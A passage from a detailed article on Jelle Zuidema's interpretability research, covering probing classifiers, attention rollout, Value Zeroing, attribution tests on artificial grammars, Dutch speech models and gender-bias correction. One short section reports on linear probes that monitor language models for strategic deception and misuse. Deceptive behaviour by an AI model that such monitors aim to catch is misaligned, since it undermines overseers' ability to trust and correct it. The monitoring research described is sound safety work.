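| Closing bracket | 5 | 5 |

The cumulative strategy adds the 2 because a minus inside a bracket becomes a plus when the bracket follows a minus. Both strategies give 5, so researchers have to look at the intermediate values to tell which one a network uses.

To test this, the researchers froze the trained GRU and recorded its hidden state after every symbol. They then trained one diagnostic classifier, or probe, to predict the cumulative value from the hidden state and another to predict the recursive value. Both probes were linear, so they could only multiply the hidden state's 15 numbers by fixed weights and add them up. The researchers chose linear probes because a more powerful probe might have computed the value itself instead of reading off one the network had already computed.

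The cumulative values were much easier to predict. Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one. A third probe predicted whether the network should currently be adding or subtracting. It was right 98% to 100% of the time for expressions with up to five numbers, and 93% of the time for those with nine.

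Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network roughly followed the cumulative strategy. The match was inexact because the predicted values changed a little with every symbol, whereas the strategy's value often stays the same for several symbols. The probes also did badly on right-branching expressions, such as 8 − (5 − (2 − 3)), in which all the brackets close at the end. Veldhoen and colleagues had not found this surprising, since left-branching expressions such as ((8 − 5) − 2) − 3 are easier to process locally. In the longer paper, the same researchers called this result inconsistent with the cumulative strategy, which requires recalling earlier signs in left-branching expressions but not in right-branching ones.

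The second reading seems right, and it makes the good results on left-branching expressions less impressive. In those expressions each number takes the sign in front of it, so a network could get them right while ignoring the brackets. The results on mixed expressions suggest that this network did use the brackets. But the analysis covers only the best of 20 trained GRUs, and others may have found a different solution.

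In 2017 the group used the method to improve training. Zuidema explains in the 2018 blog post *Word & Sentence Representations and Responsible AI* that they rewarded a network for staying close to the nearest symbolic solution, which improved its performance.

### Finding and changing grammatical number

The next step was a language model trained on real text. In *Under the Hood* (2018), Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in an existing two-layer English LSTM. They counted the model as correct if it gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. The first three authors were Amsterdam students working with Hupkes and Zuidema, and the group presented the work at a workshop in Brussels that November.

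They trained probes on different parts of the network to predict whether the main verb would be singular or plural. The table gives the probes' average accuracy over all the words of a sentence, where guessing would give 50%.

| Part of the network | Sentences the model got right | Sentences it got wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| First layer, hidden state | 74% | 57% |
| First layer, memory cell | 76% | 58% |
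| Second layer, hidden state | 90% | 62% |
| Second layer, memory cell | 91% | 65% |

The second layer therefore held the clearest information about number. To find out when that information was present, the researchers used a technique from neuroscience. They trained a separate probe for each position in the sentence and tested it at all the other positions. Probes trained at the subject did poorly at later positions, but those trained between the subject and the verb mostly worked at each other's positions. The LSTM seems to store number in one form when it reads the subject and then carry it forward in another.

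Many sentences had an "attractor", a noun of the opposite number between subject and verb, like "cats" in "the dog that chased the cats is tired". After an attractor, the probes' accuracy dipped only slightly if the model went on to choose the right verb, but fell below chance if it chose the wrong one. In the sentences the model got wrong, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before the attractor appeared. The attractor seems to have destroyed information that was poorly stored from the start.

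This suggested a way to repair the errors. The researchers stopped the LSTM just after the subject and used the probes to predict the number of the verb. They then changed the hidden state and memory cell slightly to move this prediction towards the correct number, and let the LSTM process the rest of the sentence. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the unaltered model gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". After the change, it gave "suggests" a clearly higher probability.

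Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. The test set had only 41 ordinary sentences, so the first increase was just three more correct answers, from 32 to 35. The 369 nonsense sentences, with a net gain of 18, are better evidence. The rest of the model's predictions hardly changed. The experiment showed that changing what the probes read could change what the model predicted. However, the researchers supplied the right answer each time, so the method was not a way to make the model better at grammar without their help.

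### Objections to probing

A probe is itself trained, so a high score may reflect what the probe has learned. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). As a control task, they gave every word an arbitrary label and trained a probe to predict it. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. A good probe should do well on the real task and badly on the control task.

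The Amsterdam studies predate this check, but Hupkes and colleagues had already warned that a complex probe might infer features the network doesn't use. Their arithmetic experiment also includes a partial control. The same kind of linear probe, reading the same hidden states, did much worse with the recursive values, so it could not learn just anything. The control is only partial because the recursive values may be harder to compute from the same input.

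A second worry is that the network may not use the information a probe finds. In *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018), a study of Basque, probes could often recover the grammatical information needed for the right word ending even when the network had predicted a wrong one. The probes had two hidden layers, though, so some of their success may have come from their own computation.

The intervention by Giulianelli and colleagues mainly answers the second worry. If the probes had picked up an accidental pattern that the LSTM did not use, changing the hidden state to suit the probes should not have improved the LSTM's choice of verb. The intervention also helps somewhat with the first worry, because a probe that had only memorised its training examples would be a poor guide to how to change the hidden state. But the researchers did not report changing the hidden state in random directions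 for comparison, and most of the model's errors remained. The result also does not extend to the arithmetic study, which had no such intervention.

### Who introduced probing

Zuidema's group introduced the term "diagnostic classifier", but not probing in general. His *Bio* says the group "introduced" diagnostic classification in 2016 and gives probing as another name for it. Neuroscientists had already been decoding brain recordings in much the same way for years, and in 2015 Arne Köhn used linear classifiers to test word vectors for grammatical information. In August 2016, Yossi Adi and colleagues posted a paper in which they trained classifiers to recover a sentence's length, words and word order from its vector. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio followed in October with linear "probes" for the layers of image networks. Veldhoen and colleagues presented their paper that December and cited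 neither of these 2016 papers.

Zuidema's 2018 blog post is more accurate. He writes that earlier work by other groups had inspired the method, that others were developing it in parallel, and that the 2016 paper introduced the term. Hupkes and colleagues also acknowledged the similarity to Adi's work. Their use of the method in the arithmetic study does seem distinctive, because they turned a whole strategy into a prediction for every step and tested it against a rival.

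### Probes in 2025 and 2026

Developers now also use probes to monitor language models while they run. For this purpose, reliability on inputs unlike the probe's training data matters more than explaining how the model works. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained linear probes to recognise deceptive responses from the hidden states of a large transformer. When set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses by mistake, their probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses, but they still judged it inadequate as a robust defence. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that existing kinds of probe performed poorly when inputs shifted from short to long. They developed versions that handled the shift better, and Google has used the findings in probes designed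 to detect misuse of Gemini.

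## Transformers, speech and bias since 2019, and his public statements

A probe can only find information that a researcher thought to look for. On his University of Amsterdam research page, Zuidema contrasts such methods with more open ones that can show, for example, which words were mainly responsible for a particular translation. Many of these are forms of feature attribution, which assigns each part of the input a share of the responsibility for an output. Since 2019 his group has worked on both kinds, increasingly with transformers instead of LSTMs.

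### Attention rollout

Researchers can easily plot the attention weights in each layer of a transformer, but above the first layer these weights don't reliably show which words the model is using. The hidden state of each token (a word or part of a word) already mixes information from several tokens by then. A high weight on the position of "key" in the fifth layer need not mean that the model is using the word "key", because that position also holds information from the rest of the sentence.

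Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of tracing the weights back to the original words. The simpler one, attention rollout, starts from the fact that a transformer layer adds its input to the result of attention, so each token keeps some of what it already had. To allow for this, rollout averages the layer's matrix of attention weights, W, with the identity matrix, I, which stands for every token keeping its own information:

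A = 0.5W + 0.5I

It then multiplies these matrices across all the layers. Multiplying the weights along one path through the network gives the share of information that travels by that path, and the matrix multiplication adds up the shares from all the paths.

Take two tokens and two layers. In both layers, the first token attends only to itself, while the second gives a weight of 0.6 to the first token and 0.4 to itself. Averaging with the identity matrix turns the second token's weights into 0.3 and 0.7. After two layers, its hidden state contains:

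- from the first token: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51
- from the second token: 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

Using only the last layer's weights would give 0.6 and 0.4. Multiplying the layers without the identity matrix would give 0.84 and 0.16, so the result depends heavily on the assumption that attention and the token's existing information count equally.

The other method, attention flow, treats the averaged weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow to each input token. In the same example, the maximum flow is 0.6 for the first token and 0.7 for the second. These need not add up to 1, because each is calculated separately. Flow therefore ranks the second token higher, whereas rollout ranks the first slightly higher.

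To test the methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence would be singular or plural, which it did with 96% accuracy. They replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and measured how much this changed the probability of the right answer. They also calculated gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word's vector. The table gives the rank correlations between the attention scores and these measures. The last row is for an existing model that judges whether a text is positive or negative.

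| Task, layer and comparison | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Verb number, first layer, blanking out words | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Verb number, last layer, blanking out words | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Verb number, last layer, gradients | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Sentiment, last layer, gradients | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

For the verb task, rollout is a large improvement on raw attention in the last layer. But raw attention in the first layer, where the weights refer directly to the input words, does almost as well. For the sentiment model, none of the methods is very informative. Abnar and Zuidema warned that they had made many simplifying assumptions, and that both methods would favour early words in models that can attend only to preceding text, such as GPT models.

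### Criticism and later alternatives

Researchers later extended both methods from text to images, as *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) notes. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticised Abnar and Zuidema for comparing their methods only with raw attention and for not using benchmarks that define the important words independently of the model. It proposed an alternative that combines gradients with relevance scores for each attention head (one of several attention calculations that run side by side in a layer), so it can explain each possible answer separately. Rollout uses only the attention weights, so it gives the same explanation for every possible answer.

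In another criticism, *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues called rollout's equal weighting unjustified. They also pointed out that attention-based methods ignore the rest of the layer, which contains most of the layer's parameters. Their method, Value Zeroing, sets the information that a token passes on to zero and leaves the attention weights unchanged. It then runs the rest of the layer and measures how much another token's hidden state changes.

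They tested Value Zeroing on sentences in which a single word determines the right answer. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", only "pictures" explains why the verb is "do" and not "does". They hid the verb and measured how much weight each method gave to "pictures" when the language model BERT filled the gap. Value Zeroing picked out such words better than the other methods for analysing single layers, while raw attention did worse than random scores.

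Mohebbi and colleagues also repeated the test of blanking out words. Value Zeroing had the highest correlation of any method, but only 0.26 for the original BERT and 0.31 for a version trained further on the task. Raw attention combined by rollout scored −0.10 and −0.07, so rollout's 0.71 in 2020 seems to have depended heavily on the model and the sentences. They still used rollout to combine Value Zeroing's scores across layers.

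A different approach is to turn hidden states back into words. *DecoderLens* (Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) does this for transformers in which an encoder processes the input and a decoder writes the output. It gives the decoder the output of the encoder's intermediate layers instead of its last one. The resulting text showed that lower and middle layers could already solve the simpler parts of tasks such as logical reasoning and translation.

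### Testing explanations on known grammars

It is hard to tell which of these methods to trust, because nobody knows the correct explanation. Even blanking out a word and observing the effect is only one way to measure the word's importance. Jumelet and Zuidema tried to avoid this problem by training networks on languages whose grammar they knew.

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, studied methods that score pairs of symbols. A closing bracket is correct only if it matches the right opening bracket, so a separate score for each symbol misses the most important thing about it. Their main test language consisted of properly nested round and square brackets:

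S → [S], S → (S), S → SS, S → nothing

They generated 15,000 strings of up to 20 brackets and trained a small LSTM to distinguish correct strings from copies with one bracket changed. Once the LSTM classified every string correctly, they applied the explanation methods. A good method should show that each bracket interacts most strongly with its partner. A score of 1 means the method always shows this, and random guessing gives about 0.5.

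To find out what a symbol contributes, one has to replace it with something else. Jumelet and Zuidema tried several replacements, including a vector of zeros and a bracket of the other type. They then applied the methods to a version of the transformer RoBERTa that had been further trained to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. They checked whether each word interacted most strongly with the word it depends on grammatically, as a subject depends on its verb.

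| Method | Brackets, zeros | Brackets, other type | English, zeros |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Remove both symbols together | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.702 |
| Shapley interaction index (averages a pair's effect over all combinations of the other symbols) | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.746 |
| Integrated Hessians (uses derivatives to see how one symbol changes another's effect) | 0.591 | 0.837 | 0.577 |

The choice of replacement mattered as much as the choice of method. In a simpler language, whose only rule was that the first two symbols must be the same, removing both symbols scored a perfect 1.00 with replacements from correct strings but 0.53 with replacements from incorrect ones. Another method, Archipelago, scored 0.24 with replacements from correct strings and 1.00 with replacements from incorrect ones.

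The best replacement for brackets has no obvious equivalent in English, where words do not come in two interchangeable types. Zeros worked poorly for brackets but gave some of the best scores in English. Passing a test on an artificial language is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a real one. Jumelet and Zuidema called this the "Attribution Generalisation problem". They also allowed that RoBERTa might instead rely less on grammatical dependencies than they had expected.

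The bracket test has a weakness similar to the one Zuidema found in the tamarin experiment. Changing a single bracket always leaves unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets of some type, so a network could get every answer right by counting brackets, without keeping track of nesting. The perfect scores suggest that this LSTM did more than count. If it had only counted, all the closing round brackets would have been equally good partners for an opening one, and no method could have reliably picked out the right one.

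### A grammar with 2.5 million rules

For *Transparency at the Source* (2023), Jumelet and Zuidema built an artificial language closer to English than brackets are. They derived a probabilistic context-free grammar from 500,000 sentences in books. It has about 2.5 million rules, most of which turn a category into a word. They used the grammar to generate 7.5 million sentences and trained small transformers on them.

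With real text, one can compare a language model only with other models, because nobody knows the true probability of each word. Here the grammar supplies it. For a hidden word, the formula is:

P(word | rest of sentence) = Σ P(category | rest of sentence) × P(word | category)

The sum runs over all the categories that could fill the gap. If the rest of the sentence makes a singular noun 80% likely, 1% of singular nouns are "dog", and no other category produces that word, the probability of "dog" is 0.8%. The calculation uses the same division into inside and outside that Le and Zuidema built into a neural network in 2014.

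The true probabilities also give the lowest perplexity that any model can achieve on average. For predicting hidden words, this limit was 63.9, and the best transformer reached 71.1. For predicting the next word, the limit was 183.1 and the best transformer reached 192.8, though Jumelet and Zuidema had to calculate these figures from a sample of only 1,100 words. The transformers had therefore learned to approximate the grammar's probabilities quite closely.

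A probe identified a word's grammatical category from the hidden states about 90% of the time. It did worse on words where the model's predictions were further from the true probabilities. Jumelet and Zuidema concluded that a model must represent grammatical categories to predict words well. The correlation does not establish this, since unlikely words may be difficult for both the model and the probe.

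The generated sentences also lack some of the patterns in real ones. Transformers trained on the original book sentences had much lower perplexities, 41.1 for hidden words and 115.0 for next words. Jumelet and Zuidema did not test their methods for scoring pairs of symbols on this grammar, so it remained unclear which of them would work on more realistic language.

### Learning Dutch from sound

Zuidema's recent work is largely about speech, which is closer than text to what children learn from. A recording has no spaces between words, and the same word sounds different each time. The models in these studies learned from recordings without transcripts, mostly by predicting hidden parts of the audio.

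De Heer Kloots, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?*, compared versions of the speech transformer Wav2Vec2. One had learned from 831 hours of Dutch, one from 960 hours of English, and one from 100,000 hours in 23 languages, including 4,500 hours of Dutch. The researchers then trained each to transcribe Dutch. On a separate benchmark of telephone conversations and news broadcasts, the Dutch model got 25.2% of words wrong, against 37.2% for the multilingual model and 53.1% for the English one.

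The multilingual model was trained on over five times as much Dutch speech as the Dutch model, but that speech came from debates in the European Parliament. The Dutch model's recordings included ordinary conversations, so its advantage may come partly from the kind of speech and not just the language.

The researchers also examined how the models represented individual speech sounds before being trained to transcribe. The Dutch model had a clear advantage when they used trained probes, but a much smaller one when they tested whether two examples of the same sound had more similar hidden states than examples of different sounds. This may be because information specific to Dutch takes up only a small part of the hidden state, which a probe can pick out but which hardly affects overall similarity. A researcher who used only the similarity test could have concluded that the training language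 made little difference.

De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, asked when such information appears during training. They trained six models on the same 831 hours of Dutch speech and, at every thousandth step up to 100,000, measured nine kinds of information, from basic acoustics through speech sounds, syllables and words to grammatical dependencies. For most kinds, they measured how the hidden states were arranged instead of using diagnostic classifiers, which can miss small changes during training.

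The Wav2Vec2 models learned acoustic information first and grammar last. One of them overtook a comparison model trained on non-speech sounds on most measures after about 10,000 steps, but took about 25,000 steps to do so on grammatical categories and about 50,000 on dependencies. When the researchers continued training to 200,000 steps, only the information about dependencies kept improving consistently.

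Grammar may develop later than word recognition because a model has to recognise words before it can learn how they combine, or just because grammar requires information from a longer stretch of speech. De Heer Kloots and colleagues suggested suppressing information about words during training to see whether grammar still develops.

The order also depended on what the models had to predict. Two were trained with HuBERT, a method in which the model predicts labels for masked stretches of audio. Two more learned from labels based on the first pair's hidden states. In this second pair, the different kinds of information developed more nearly in parallel, and the best scores for everything beyond acoustics were higher than in the first. This means the order in the Wav2Vec2 models is not simply a consequence of how Dutch works. Training one pair on labels derived from the other is a little like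 iterated learning, though de Heer Kloots and colleagues do not make the comparison.

### Correcting gender bias

In August 2020, Zuidema and Hupkes gave an interview about interpretability to the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Zuidema used Google Translate to translate a Dutch sentence about a doctor and her handbag into Turkish and back, and the doctor became a man. He compared correcting such biases to giving someone medicine, because both can have side effects. He explained that a model has perhaps billions of parameters, and nobody can know in advance which one to adjust or what else will change.

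*Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (Chintam, Beloch and colleagues, 2023), which Zuidema co-wrote, gives an example of these side effects. The researchers studied GPT-2 small, a language model that tends to continue "The nurse said that" with "she" and "The doctor said that" with "he". They wanted to know which of its 144 attention heads carry the bias.

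They ran the model on a sentence such as "The nurse said that" and then on "The man said that". They then repeated the first run, replacing one head's output with its output from the second. If this made "he" much more likely, the head probably contributed to the bias. They used this kind of swap in three search methods, including a new one called DiffMask+. Five heads were in the top ten of all three.

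Next, they retrained different parts of the model on text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. The table shows the percentage change from the original model, averaged over five runs. Positive numbers are improvements. CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and Professions are tests of gender bias.

| Part retrained | Perplexity | Grammar | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
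| Whole model | −44.2 | −3.9 | −1.4 | +4.6 | +2.3 |
| Last four attention layers | −12.6 | −3.4 | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.2 |
| Ten random heads | −17.0 | −3.0 | −0.2 | +1.9 | +1.3 |
| Ten heads found by DiffMask+ | −17.5 | −2.4 | +4.8 | +0.9 | +2.9 |

Retraining only the ten heads found by DiffMask+ did far less damage than retraining the whole model. It still raised perplexity by 17.5%, a substantial increase, although Chintam and colleagues described the harm from such narrow changes as minimal. Retraining ten random heads raised perplexity almost as much, so the damage seems to come from the retraining itself and not from removing the bias.

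The benefit was also modest. On CrowS-Pairs, the share of cases in which the model preferred the more stereotyped of two sentences fell from 58% to 55%, where 50% would mean no preference. On WinoBias, retraining the same ten heads made little difference, while retraining the whole model helped. The Professions result is the least informative, since the researchers had used those sentences to find the heads. Chintam and colleagues thought the tests might measure different forms of bias, stored in different parts of the model.

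In *The Birth of Bias* (2022), Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues followed an LSTM as it learned from Wikipedia and found that it came to represent female and male gender differently. A correction for gender bias that treats the two representations as symmetrical could therefore introduce a new bias.

### Public statements on AI

In the Trouw interview, Zuidema also opposed requiring developers to make AI explainable by design. He thought such systems would not be good enough. He preferred "explainable by hard work", which meant accepting that a neural network is a black box and developing ways to study it, much as scientists study a living organism.

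In October 2026 he put more weight on explanations. The local newspaper WeesperNieuws summarised his views in *Weesper AI-onderzoeker Jelle Zuidema te gast bij Science Café Weesp* (2026), which announced a talk he was due to give later that month. According to the newspaper, he believes that users must be able to understand how a model reaches its output, and that "the computer says so" is not enough. If people cannot explain a system well enough, they may have to conclude that AI is unsuitable for the task. The article also mentions that programmers can take explainability into account from the start.

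These views are compatible, since the first is mainly about how to build AI and the second about when to use it. But given his own research, the second is a demanding standard, because an explanation can look convincing and still be wrong. People would need to test the explanation as well as the system.

Zuidema discussed ChatGPT in a 2023 interview, republished in the University of Amsterdam's *How do you humanise talking machines (but without the bad parts)?* (2024). He wanted a measured debate and saw no point in dismissing language models as plagiarism, because so many people were already using them. He thought it more useful to ask which jobs would change and what would happen to the self-worth of copywriters. He expected language models to make patient teaching assistants. He also said it was hard to stop them from inventing facts or repeating stereotypes, because nobody knew what their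 parameters meant.

He called logical reasoning one of the biggest challenges for language models. In the article's example, ChatGPT is given a riddle in which five T-shirts dry in the sun in five hours, and it answers that 30 T-shirts would take 30 hours. This no longer fairly describes the strongest models. Zuidema also admitted that his team had only managed to work out how models solve very simple logic puzzles.

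In 2023, he and four co-authors published a comment in *Nature* on how researchers should respond to conversational AI.

Zuidema does not seem to have said publicly whether language models understand language, whether they could be sentient or how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. He comes closest to the first question on his undated University of Amsterdam research page, where he says that neural networks have difficulty combining words into nested phrases while working out what the phrases mean, but he uses this as evidence about how the human brain evolved. On risk, he told the University of Amsterdam that he hoped the government would require the use of language models to meet safety standards. The dangers he had mentioned were false information, stereotypes and hateful language, so this is little evidence of his view of more extreme risks.
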